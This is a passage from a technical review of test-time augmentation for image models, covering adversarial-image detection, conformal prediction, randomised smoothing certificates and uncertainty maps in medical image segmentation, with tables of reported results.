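| Clean images only | +0.009 |
| Blur, weather and digital corruptions | +0.002 |

When they tested on blurred images after training on the other families, adding consistency lowered the AUROC by 0.046.

Attacked images give the clearest advantage. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, repeatedly adjusts the pixels to push the classifier towards a wrong answer. A budget of 2/255 means that no pixel value may change by more than two of its 255 steps. These are the AUROCs for telling clean images from attacked ones:

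| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Consistency score | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Movement of internal features | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Confidence does worse than guessing because the attack makes the network assign very high confidence to its wrong answers. The attack often depends on a precise pattern of pixels, which a mild alteration disturbs. The method in the last row measures how far the same six alterations move the activations before the final layer. It was the best of the three at every budget, but it requires access to the model's internals.

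An attacker who knows about the check can work around it. Kalita and Singh gave the attack a second goal, to keep the wrong answer stable under the six alterations, and varied the weight on that goal. At a budget of 8/255, the results were:

| Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

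They conclude that an attacker can rarely fool the model while keeping its predictions stable across copies. The results at a weight of 5 support this, but at a weight of 1 the attack still succeeded 86% of the time and the detector was noticeably weaker. They tried only one kind of adaptive attack and do not claim robustness.

Bahat and colleagues found a similar weakness on ImageNet in 2019. Their mirror-image check was nearly perfect against attackers who did not know about it, but informed attackers evaded it every time with barely visible changes. Computing the probabilities at a low temperature before comparing them cut the evasion rate to 53% and forced the attacker to distort the image visibly.

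### Certifying a label without making copies

The inequality also gives a way to identify predictions that mild alterations are unlikely to change. It needs some unlabelled images and a tolerated failure rate β:

1. Run the network on each unlabelled image and its six altered copies.
2. For each image, multiply the largest of the six displacements by √2 and record the result.
3. Sort these values and pick a threshold that only a share β of them exceed. With 1,000 images and β = 0.05, this is the 951st smallest value.
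4. Run each new image once, without copies, and certify its label if the logit margin exceeds the threshold.

A certified label can change only if the new image's own value from step 2 exceeds the threshold. For images drawn from the same source as the unlabelled ones, the probability of this is at most β. The reasoning comes from conformal prediction, which the next section covers.

The guarantee held in all 84 evaluations. At β = 0.05, the method certified 23% of images on average, and 0.02% of all images were certified and then changed label. The guarantee is much looser than these results, because it allows up to 5% of all images to be certified and then change label, which is about a fifth of the 23% certified.

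Coverage ranged from 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images with convolutional networks to 63.5% of STL-10 images with transformers. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the method certified less than 1%. Certified predictions were correct 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest. The certificate does not guarantee that a prediction is correct, but it selects images with large margins, and large-margin predictions are more often correct.

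### Stable errors

All the copies pass through the same weights, so the network can repeat a learned mistake on every copy. On OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans in four classes, a frozen ResNet-18 was right 63% of the time, yet 91% of its labels stayed the same under the alterations. Part of that stability is an artefact, because the scans are only 28 pixels wide and the 2-degree rotation left them unchanged, which guaranteed one agreement in six.

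Kalita and Singh first considered whether features learned from ordinary photographs caused the problem. A ResNet-18 trained only on retinal scans had the same problem, so those features cannot be the whole explanation.

Another cause was a difference in class frequencies. Drusen, small deposits under the retina, appeared in 8% of the training scans but 25% of the test scans. The frozen ResNet-18 correctly classified only 12% of the test scans with drusen, and its wrong predictions for these scans were as stable across augmented copies as its other predictions. A network biased towards the healthy class will classify a scan as healthy with or without a little blur.

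One remedy is to add to each class's logit the logarithm of the ratio of its test frequency to its training frequency. This raises the drusen logit by about 1.8 relative to the logit for healthy scans. Across the OCTMNIST models, the correction increased the share of drusen recognised from 14% to 53% and closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency when it used the true test frequencies. It closed only about 15% of the gap when the frequencies were estimated from unlabelled scans.

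To confirm the cause, Kalita and Singh created the same imbalance in CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The network then recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but 82% of its labels for them stayed the same when the images were altered.

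## Prediction sets and certified predictions from many copies

Copies of an image can also support formal guarantees. Conformal prediction returns a list of classes that contains the true class at a rate the user chooses, and transformed copies can make the list shorter. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies and proves that small enough changes to the image cannot alter the result.

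### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction works with any trained classifier, but it needs labelled images that played no part in training. With 99 such images and a target of 90%, the steps are:

1. Run the classifier on each labelled image and add up the probabilities of the true class and every class ranked above it. This sum is the image's score. (In practice only a random fraction of the true class's own probability counts, which avoids needlessly long lists.)
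2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. For n images and an error rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new image, work out the score that each class would have if it were the true one, and list every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.96. The photograph from the first section has probabilities of 0.50 for dog, 0.45 for cat and 0.05 for fox. The scores are therefore 0.50, 0.95 and 1.00, so the list contains dog and cat.

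Coverage is the share of lists that contain the true class. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the threshold at least 90% of the time. Kalita and Singh's no-flip certificate uses the same argument. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but its lists are longer.

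### Shorter lists from transformed copies

The lists can be very sensitive to how the image is presented. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* reports that mirroring the images changed the list's length for 75% of ImageNet photographs at 99% coverage. The team therefore replaced the classifier's probabilities, in both calibration and prediction, with a combination of its predictions over transformed copies, using one learned weight per transformation, as in AugTTA.

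Coverage still holds because the calibration images and the new images go through the same fixed procedure. But the weights must be learned from other labelled images. An earlier draft of *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* explains that weights that overfit the calibration images would produce different scores for those images than for new ones, so the threshold would no longer be valid.

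These are the average list lengths for a ResNet-50, without and with 12 weighted transformations. The scoring rule, RAPS, penalizes long lists.

| Dataset | 90% coverage | 95% coverage | 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 2.55 → 2.31 (−9%) | 5.64 → 4.89 (−13%) | 37.8 → 31.2 (−17%) |
| iNaturalist (10,000 species) | 2.91 → 2.63 (−10%) | 7.99 → 6.68 (−16%) | 61.4 → 53.2 (−13%) |
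| CUB-Birds (200 species) | 2.04 → 1.89 (−7%) | 3.62 → 3.57 (−1%) | 15.3 → 14.0 (−8%) |

The percentage reductions at 99% coverage are as large as at other levels, but they have little practical value because a list of 31 classes is hardly more useful than one of 38. The results at 99% are also noisy because the threshold depends on few images. On CUB-Birds, it depends on the 23 or so highest-scoring images out of the roughly 2,300 used to set it.

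The lists shrink mainly because averaging moves the true class up the ranking even when it stays far from the top, for example from 200th place to 100th. Averaging corrected the top answer for only 3% of the images whose lists became shorter, so accuracy understates the benefit of averaging. The classes with the longest lists gained the most.

Learning the weights took 20% of the labelled images, which left fewer for setting the threshold. The team found this worthwhile on ImageNet and iNaturalist, where they had 25,000 and 50,000 labelled images. The benefit was inconsistent on CUB-Birds, which had fewer than 3,000.

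The labels may not be necessary, since a plain average over a simpler policy of a random crop and a mirror image gave ImageNet lists of 2.33, 4.91 and 31.7 classes at the three coverage levels, almost the same as the 12 weighted transformations. But this depends on the scoring rule. Across RAPS and a rule without the length penalty, plain averaging did worse than the original predictions in 4 of 18 comparisons.

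A larger network is again a strong alternative to test-time augmentation. A single pass of ResNet-152 gave lists averaging 2.11, 4.38 and 29.6 classes, shorter at every level than those from ResNet-50 with all the augmented copies of each image.

### What coverage leaves out

Coverage is an average over images. A system can reach 90% coverage with 95% on common cases and 45% on the difficult cases that make up the other tenth (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90). For a patient in the difficult group, the list has only a 45% chance of containing the right diagnosis, and there is no way to tell this from the list.

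The guarantee also fails when new images differ from the calibration images. If fog pushes the true class down the ranking, a threshold set on clear photographs is too low. The team tested four kinds of corruption from ImageNet-C with thresholds set on clean images. The copies still shortened the lists without reducing coverage further, but they could not restore the guarantee.

### Randomised smoothing

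Randomised smoothing is test-time augmentation with random noise as the policy and a vote as the aggregation rule. It needs no assumption about where the image came from. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed prediction as the class that the network *f* returns most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value:

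$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

If the winning class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, they prove that no change to the image smaller than R can alter the smoothed prediction, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

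Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. With two classes, the proof works as follows:

1. An attacker who moves the image by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *d*.
2. The network labels 90% of the original cloud "cat", but the shape of the "cat" region is unknown. The worst possible shape has a flat edge at right angles to the attacker's movement.
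3. For 90% of the cloud to lie inside that edge, the edge must be 1.28σ from the centre. After the move, the share labelled "cat" is Φ(1.28 − d/σ).
4. This share stays above one half until d reaches 1.28σ, which is 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the two probabilities alone cannot justify a larger radius.

A radius of 0.64 is small. It allows a single pixel value to change by 163 of its 255 steps, but a change spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image can move each value by only 0.4 of a step. An attack that shifts every value by two steps moves the image a distance of 3.0, well outside the radius.

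### Noise training and its cost in accuracy

The formula holds for any network, but one trained only on clean photographs usually produces useless certificates. At σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy of a 224 × 224 image lies at a distance of about 194 from the original, about 300 times the radius in the example. The network's training included no images this noisy, so its votes scatter and no class wins clearly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply when the network has not been trained with noise.

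Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50 on images with the same level of noise. Certified accuracy at radius *r* is the share of test images for which the answer is correct and the certified radius is at least *r*. These are their ImageNet results:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy | Certified, r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
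| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76%, so smoothing cost between 9 and 32 points of accuracy.

A newer approach places a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, so the classifier doesn't need to be trained on noisy images. Lei, Berner and colleagues (*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, 2025) tested this with a diffusion model as the denoiser and a vision transformer that scores 81.35% on clean images. The smoothed version scored 76.2% on a sample of 500 images, a much smaller loss.

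### How many copies a certificate needs

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to pick the likely top class, then classify 100,000 fresh copies to calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, they certify a radius of σΦ⁻¹(bound); otherwise, the method abstains.

The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the bound is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 100 copies the limit is 1.5σ. The table contains zeros because, at σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only 0.95.

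Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, although the method abstained on 12% of images.

*RRISE* avoids most of this work by training a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then using conformal calibration to turn its predictions into radii. Its certificates therefore also depend on new images resembling the calibration images, which ordinary smoothing does not require.

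### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen considerably since 2019, mostly through better networks and denoisers:

| Method | Noisy copies | Accuracy | Certified, r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 100,000 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Lei and colleagues, largest model | 100,000 | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
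| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT, σ = 0.5 | 10,000 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Noise level chosen per image | 10,000 per stage | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

Lei and colleagues trained one network to handle noisy images without a separate denoiser. They fine-tuned it separately for each noise level, so the figures in their row probably come from more than one version of the network. They tested on 500 images, which gives a standard error of about two points, so the small differences between the second and third rows mean little.

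The last two rows come from Sun, Mao and Vechev's *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025). Low noise gives better accuracy at small radii, but large radii require high noise, so they train a second network to choose the noise level for each image. The proof still holds if the chosen level is constant throughout the certified radius. To ensure this, they smooth the second network too and report the smaller of the two networks' certified radii.

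At most radii, the method beats earlier ways of adapting the noise. But on ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than the adaptive method at every tested radius up to 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1.0 did better at 2.0 (24.0% against 17.0%). The adaptive method's advantage is that one system gives reasonable results at both small and large radii.

Some networks can certify predictions without copies. *LipNeXt* (2026) builds networks whose outputs cannot change by more than the input does, so the top class's lead in a single pass gives a certified radius. Its two-billion-parameter model, trained for a radius of 1, has 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius. Smoothing certifies more than twice as many images correctly, but needs thousands of times as many passes.

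### What a certificate leaves out

A certified answer can be wrong. If a network mistakes a husky in the snow for a wolf on nearly every noisy copy, smoothing certifies "wolf" with a large radius. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that always returns the same class, so its answers are certified at every radius. On the New York skin images described earlier, always answering "benign" would give a certified accuracy of 74% at any radius. Readers therefore need to consider certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy and, on unbalanced data, with the results for each class.

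The certificate also covers only changes within its radius. Rotating a photograph or adding fog usually changes the image by much more than that, even if a person would barely notice.

Discarding some of the copies before the vote can invalidate a certificate. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) considers a system that drops nine out of ten noisy copies, for instance because the network is not confident about them. If 90% of the remaining copies are labelled "cat", the usual formula with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. But only 9% of all the copies were both kept and labelled "cat", and a small change to the image can alter which copies are kept.

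Their correction counts the discarded copies in the total. With 9% for "cat" and 1% for "dog", the valid radius is 0.25 × (−1.34 + 2.33), or about 0.25. The error also occurs in practice. Khilji and colleagues found images on which a published confidence filter changed its answer inside the radius given by the usual formula.

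## Uncertainty maps in medical image segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image instead of the image as a whole. It might mark each pixel of a retinal photograph as vessel or background, or each voxel of a brain scan as tumour or healthy tissue. Averaging the network's predictions over transformed copies of an image can make the segmentation slightly more accurate. A map of where the predictions vary between copies could also help a doctor decide which parts of the segmentation to check.

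### Mapping predictions back before averaging

Mirroring an image does not change its class, but it moves every pixel. Each prediction must therefore go through the inverse transformation before averaging, so that it lines up with the original image. If f is the network and t₁ to t_M are the transformations, copy m gives the probability map p_m, and the mean at pixel i is

$$p_m = t_m^{-1}\big(f(t_m(x))\big), \qquad \bar p_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,i}$$

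Two of the earlier whole-image scores, the variance across copies and the entropy of the mean, then apply to each pixel. With two classes, the entropy at pixel i depends only on the probabilities p̄ᵢ and 1 − p̄ᵢ.

Take a strip of four pixels with a vessel at the left end. The numbers are the probabilities of "vessel":

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
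| Mirror image, before mapping back | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Mirror image, after mapping back | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Variance | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Averaging changes pixel 2 from vessel to background. Both scores are highest at this pixel, which is at the vessel's edge. Without the mapping step, the means would be 0.50, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.45, and the vessel would disappear.

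Flips and quarter turns only reorder pixels, so the inverse is exact. A rotation by 15 degrees puts most pixels between grid positions, so the software has to blend neighbouring values, once in the image and again in the prediction. Suppose the network detects a vessel one pixel wide with a probability of 1, and rotating the prediction back places the vessel halfway between two pixels. Each pixel then gets 0.5. The variance between this prediction and an exact copy is 0.0625 at both pixels, although the network detected the vessel both times.

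Blending matters less for large, rounded objects. In the 2020 study *Polyp Segmentation with Fully Convolutional Deep Neural Networks*, averaging over 24 rotations in 15-degree steps raised one network's median score from 0.90 to 0.92.

In three-dimensional scans, slices are often several times thicker than the pixels within them are wide. Quarter turns within a slice are exact, but turning such a scan on its side requires resampling. If the classes include pairs such as "left kidney" and "right kidney", a left-right flip also requires swapping the two labels when mapping the prediction back.

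When test-time augmentation includes crops, the average at each voxel should include only the augmented copies that contain that voxel. TorchIO's *Test-time augmentation (TTA)*, a guide to a software library for medical scans, lists crops as invertible but notes that the inverse fills the lost voxels with zeros. A plain average of foreground probabilities would count those zeros as confident predictions of background.

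The guide's example draws eight random flips of a scan. A scan has eight possible flips along its three axes, and eight random draws produce about five different ones on average. Running each flip once gives more variety for the same computation.

### Wang and colleagues' model of the scanner

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, gave the procedure a formal basis. They treat a scan X as one of many that a scanner could have recorded of the same underlying image X₀:

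$$X = \mathcal{T}_\beta(X_0) + e$$

Here β describes the position, angle and size of the anatomy in the scan, and e is noise. Their true values are unknown, so the method samples them:

1. Draw a flip, rotation, scale and noise pattern at random.
2. Subtract the noise and undo the transformation, which gives one candidate for X₀.
3. Run the network on this candidate.
4. Reapply the transformation to the predicted labels, so that they line up with the actual scan.
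5. Repeat 20 to 40 times, give each pixel its most frequent label, and compute the entropy of the votes.

If the network labels a pixel "brain" in 15 of 20 augmented copies and "background" in the other 5, the entropy of the labels is 0.56. If it gives the same label in all 20, the entropy is zero, even if the network was barely confident each time.

The sampling range is supposed to reflect how scans vary in practice. Rotations through the full circle make sense for fetal brains because a fetus can lie in any direction. Wang and colleagues used the same range around all three axes for brain tumours, although adult patients lie in a scanner in much the same position. For those scans, the sampled rotations are closer to ordinary augmentation than to a model of how the images were acquired.

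The study compared test-time augmentation with Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves the image unchanged and randomly deactivates units of the network on each pass. The test data were 50 three-dimensional scans of brain tumours and 1,180 MRI slices from 16 fetuses. The main score was Dice, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 90, Dice is 90%.

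| Task and network | Augmentation in training | One pass | Dropout | Transformed copies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal brain, U-Net | No | 90.26% | 90.38% | 91.64% | 91.88% |
| Fetal brain, U-Net | Yes | 91.93% | 92.00% | 92.88% | 92.90% |
| Brain tumour, 3D U-Net | No | 87.26% | 87.55% | 88.58% | 88.75% |
| Brain tumour, 3D U-Net | Yes | 88.43% | 88.52% | 89.41% | 89.60% |

Across all six networks in the study, transformed copies raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.4 points, while dropout added at most 0.3. The gain was always larger for the version of each network trained without augmentation, the opposite of the heavy losses on tiny medical images described earlier. Accuracy stopped improving at about 20 copies for the fetal slices and 40 for the tumour scans.

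The method's main advantage was in flagging confident errors. In several examples, a single pass marked too much or too little tissue, and the dropout map showed uncertainty only along the outline, so the mislabeled region appeared reliable. The map from transformed copies highlighted most of that region. Across the test images, the error rate among low-uncertainty pixels rose more steeply for dropout than for transformed copies.

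This part of the evidence consists of plots and selected images, without a summary score such as AUROC. Dropout may also be a weak baseline. *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation* (2025) found that dropout maps did not reliably show where a brain-tumour network made errors.

Wang and colleagues measure uncertainty for a whole structure by dividing the standard deviation of its volume across the augmented copies by the mean volume. For example, volumes of 95, 100 and 105 millilitres give a score of 0.04. This score does not depend on the structure's size, and it rose as the Dice score fell.

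### Cell segmentation

*Test-time augmentation for deep learning-based cell segmentation on microscopy images* (Moshkov, Mathe and colleagues, 2020) tested two kinds of network on fluorescence and tissue images. It used the original image and only exact transformations of it: two flips and rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

U-Net separates cell nuclei from background, so Moshkov and colleagues averaged its six probability maps and marked every pixel above 0.5 as nucleus. Mask R-CNN outlines each nucleus as a separate object, and it may detect a nucleus in one copy of the image and miss it in another. They therefore matched objects between copies if their shared area was at least half of their combined area. They kept an object if it appeared in most copies and decided its outline by a majority vote on each pixel.

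Mask R-CNN's score is the number of correctly found nuclei divided by the total number of correct, false and missed ones, averaged over ten overlap thresholds. Test-time augmentation raised it by about 0.01 on the fluorescence images and one tissue test set, and by about 0.02 on the other tissue sets. It also raised the score of the best existing method for a 2018 competition from 0.633 to 0.644, a useful gain given that 0.017 separated the top two teams.

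Segmentation got slightly worse on some images, mostly at the cell borders. Averaging also lowered U-Net's scores on the fluorescence images early in training. The paper placed this decline in the first 30 to 50 of 200 passes over the training data, but its U-Net scores were wrong. *Author Correction* (Moshkov, Mathe and colleagues, 2021) extended the decline to the first 50 to 100 passes and reported a gain on tissue images at almost every stage of training, rather than at every stage. A half-trained network has probably not yet learned to treat a cell the same way in every orientation.

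Because of the extra passes, Moshkov and colleagues recommend the procedure mainly where a single prediction needs little computation.

### Noise in the data or ignorance in the model

Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a tumour whose edge is too blurred for experts to agree on. More training images would not remove it, but a better scan or a second opinion may help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for example when a type of tumour is missing from its training data. Training on suitable new images would reduce it.

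Wang and colleagues call the uncertainty from transformed copies of an image aleatoric because augmentation varies the input, whereas dropout varies the model. Ayhan and Berens had also called it aleatoric in 2018, but Hu and colleagues described it as epistemic in 2019. Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) point out in *ValUES* that neither side had tested its claim.

They treat the entropy of the mean prediction as the average entropy of the predictions on the augmented copies plus the disagreement between those predictions, which is the mutual information from the earlier section.

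Suppose training has made the network's predictions identical for all transformed copies of each training image. If its predictions then disagree across copies of a new image, that image must differ from the training set, and adding it to the set would remove the disagreement. The disagreement is therefore epistemic uncertainty, which is by definition uncertainty that more data can remove. A blurred edge, however, can lead a perfectly invariant network to output 0.5 on every copy, which gives high average entropy but no disagreement.

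Real networks never become perfectly invariant, so Kahl and colleagues also ran experiments. To measure aleatoric uncertainty, they correlated each map with where several annotators' outlines differed. To measure epistemic uncertainty, they used AUROC to test whether the score could identify images unlike the training data. The images showed artificial spheres with blurred edges, lung nodules that four people had outlined, and street scenes. For the street scenes, they trained the network on video-game images and used real photographs as the unfamiliar images.

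| | Spheres | Nodules, new texture | Nodules, malignant | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation with annotators' disagreement** | | | | |
| Average entropy of copies | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Disagreement between copies | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.16 |
| **AUROC for unfamiliar images** | | | | |
| Average entropy of copies | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Disagreement between copies | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
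| Disagreement between five networks | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

On the spheres and street scenes, disagreement between predictions on the augmented copies detected unfamiliar images about as well as an ensemble did, but it measured ambiguity poorly. Kahl and colleagues conclude that augmentation is best suited to estimating epistemic uncertainty and that their results disprove Wang and colleagues' assumption.

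The lung nodule results support this less clearly. The two scores detected malignant nodules equally well, and both correlated somewhat with the annotators' disagreement. The texture experiment had only 20 unfamiliar nodules. The scores overlap partly because annotators disagree mainly at a nodule's edge, where networks are also least stable. *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case* likewise found that aleatoric and epistemic maps, whether from ensembles or dropout, mainly highlighted the edges of throat tumours.

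Whether the uncertainty should be called aleatoric or epistemic also depends on which score a user computes. The entropy of the mean prediction contains both parts. The vote entropy of Wang and colleagues is zero whenever the copies agree on a label, so it omits the part that Kahl and colleagues identify as aleatoric. A network trained to reproduce the range of annotators' outlines is a better choice for mapping real ambiguity. One such network reached a correlation of 0.70 on the street scenes, compared with 0.26 for the average entropy of copies.

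### Deferring pixels or whole cases

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, studies what to do with an uncertainty map once it exists. The task is to find vessels in 20 retinal photographs and hand the least trustworthy pixels to a person. The study compares six exact transformations (the same set that Moshkov and colleagues used) with 30 dropout passes, under three rules:

- A global rule defers every pixel whose uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold.
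- An adaptive rule defers the most uncertain 25% of each image.
- A confidence-aware rule multiplies the uncertainty u by 1 − c, where c = 2|p − 0.5|, and defers pixels with a high product.

Under the confidence-aware rule, a pixel with u = 0.05 and a vessel probability of 0.52 scores 0.048, while one with the same u and a probability of 0.92 scores 0.008.

| Uncertainty map | Rule | Pixels deferred | Error rate on the rest | Reduction in error rate |
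|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Global | 33.4% | 4.84% | 26.5% |
| Dropout | Adaptive | 25.0% | 3.79% | 42.4% |
| Dropout | Confidence-aware | 10.9% | 3.37% | 48.8% |
| Transformed copies | Global | 13.2% | 2.87% | 55.1% |
| Transformed copies | Adaptive | 25.0% | 1.31% | 79.5% |
| Transformed copies | Confidence-aware | 12.1% | 2.88% | 55.1% |

The error rates before deferral were 6.58% for dropout and 6.40% for the copies. The copies detected wrong pixels with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.722 for dropout. Maganti's explanation is that most errors occur at vessel edges and thin tips, where the output is sensitive to orientation, while dropout spreads uncertainty over wide areas.

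The size of this lead is doubtful because the paper's figures conflict. Its comparison of computing requirements gives 30-pass dropout an AUROC of 0.838, which cuts the lead from 0.159 to 0.043. The same comparison gives dropout a running time of 1.42 seconds instead of 2.65, so the copies would be 1.7 times as fast, not 3.1. A test of fixed budgets reports error reductions of 61.3% at 20% deferral and 75.4% at 30% for the adaptive rule, which conflict with the 79.5% reported at 25%.

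The two methods also use different scores, mutual information for dropout and variance for the copies. Variance tends to be larger when the mean probability is near 0.5, so it already contains some of the information in ordinary confidence. Adding confidence to the dropout score, as the third rule does, removed more error than the adaptive rule while deferring less than half as many pixels. Adding confidence to the variance of the copies made little difference.

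Ordinary confidence may therefore account for much of the result, but the study never tests it alone. It assigns the single pass an AUROC of 0.500, as if every pixel were equally certain, although the network outputs a probability for each pixel. For whole images, Kalita and Singh found that single-pass confidence usually beat agreement between copies, so it is the most important baseline.

Deferring 25% of the pixels also leaves a person with a lot to review. Vessels typically fill only 10% to 15% of a retinal photograph, so the person would review more pixels than there are vessel pixels. Only about 22% of the deferred pixels were wrong. All three rules miss errors with low uncertainty, such as a thin vessel that the network confidently labels as background on every copy.

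A clinic may prefer to defer whole cases. Maganti recommends this when the pixel-level AUROC falls below about 0.70, but did not test it. Kahl and colleagues tested deferral on lung nodules. They ranked the nodules by uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain, and averaged the remaining error (1 minus Dice) over all possible cut-offs. With test-time augmentation, one version of the uncertainty score gave an average error of 0.168. A random order would give about 0.182 and a perfect one 0.128, so the ranking achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over random. An ensemble of five networks achieved about 31% and a single pass about 16%.

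Kahl and colleagues call test-time augmentation a lightweight alternative to ensembles. It requires less training, but on these 3D scans it used 16 forward passes (eight flips, each with and without noise), compared with five for the ensemble.

Turning a map into one score per case requires further choices. Adding up the uncertainty of all pixels gives large nodules high scores because they have longer edges. Kahl and colleagues instead tried the most uncertain small patch and the mean over pixels above a threshold, and the better choice varied between datasets. Rescaling can also hide differences between cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses a map from four flips to help a second network redraw boundaries, divides the map by its own maximum. The most uncertain pixel in every image then scores 1, so a user could not use the maximum to tell which images were difficult overall.

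### Radiotherapy scans

*Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (Brioso, Mondo and colleagues, 2026) includes the baseline that Maganti omits. Its network outlines the lymph nodes and spleen on CT scans for radiotherapy planning. A missed lymph node may receive too little radiation, but a doctor can't thoroughly check the hundreds of slices in a scan. The researchers therefore measured the share of missed voxels that fell within the most uncertain 1% or 2% of the scan.

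The augmented versions used five copies with rotations of up to 5 degrees, small shifts and slight intensity changes. The results are averages over 20 test patients. ECE covers only the region near the true and predicted boundaries.

| Method | Dice | ECE | Missed voxels flagged, 1% budget | 2% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.838 | 0.062 | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| One network, temperature scaling | 0.838 | 0.031 | 88.1% | 96.9% |
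| One network, transformed copies | 0.837 | 0.042 | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| Five networks | 0.843 | 0.058 | 74.7% | 74.9% |
| Five networks, temperature scaling | 0.843 | 0.031 | 91.0% | 98.2% |
| Five checkpoints from one training run | 0.840 | 0.048 | 91.7% | 98.4% |

Transformed copies did not improve the outlines, unlike in the 2019 experiments. They made the uncertainty map much more useful, but temperature scaling did nearly as well with a single pass.

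Temperature scaling probably helped deferral by separating voxels that had been tied. The unscaled network seems to have given so many voxels probabilities of almost exactly 0 or 1 that their entropies were all rounded to zero, so they could not be ranked. This would explain why doubling the budget from 1% to 2% added almost nothing for that network. Maganti argues that temperature scaling cannot help deferral because dividing the logits by a constant cannot change which of two voxels is more uncertain, but this overlooks ties caused by rounding. When augmentation improves an uncertainty map, it is worth checking whether temperature scaling, or storing the logits more precisely, does the same.

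Flagging even 1% of the voxels in a three-dimensional scan marks a large volume. An average scan here has about 62 million voxels, so 1% is about 620,000 voxels, or 4.3 litres of scanned space. The reported overlap scores imply that only about one in six of the flagged voxels was wrong.

Neither Maganti nor Brioso and colleagues measured whether the maps help doctors. Brioso and colleagues cite two earlier studies, of lung and prostate cancer, in which uncertainty information highlighted critical regions and reduced editing time. They also cite a survey in which radiation oncologists valued an interface's slider for hiding low uncertainty values. This evidence concerns uncertainty maps in general, so it does not show that maps from transformed copies of an image are better than those from a single pass.

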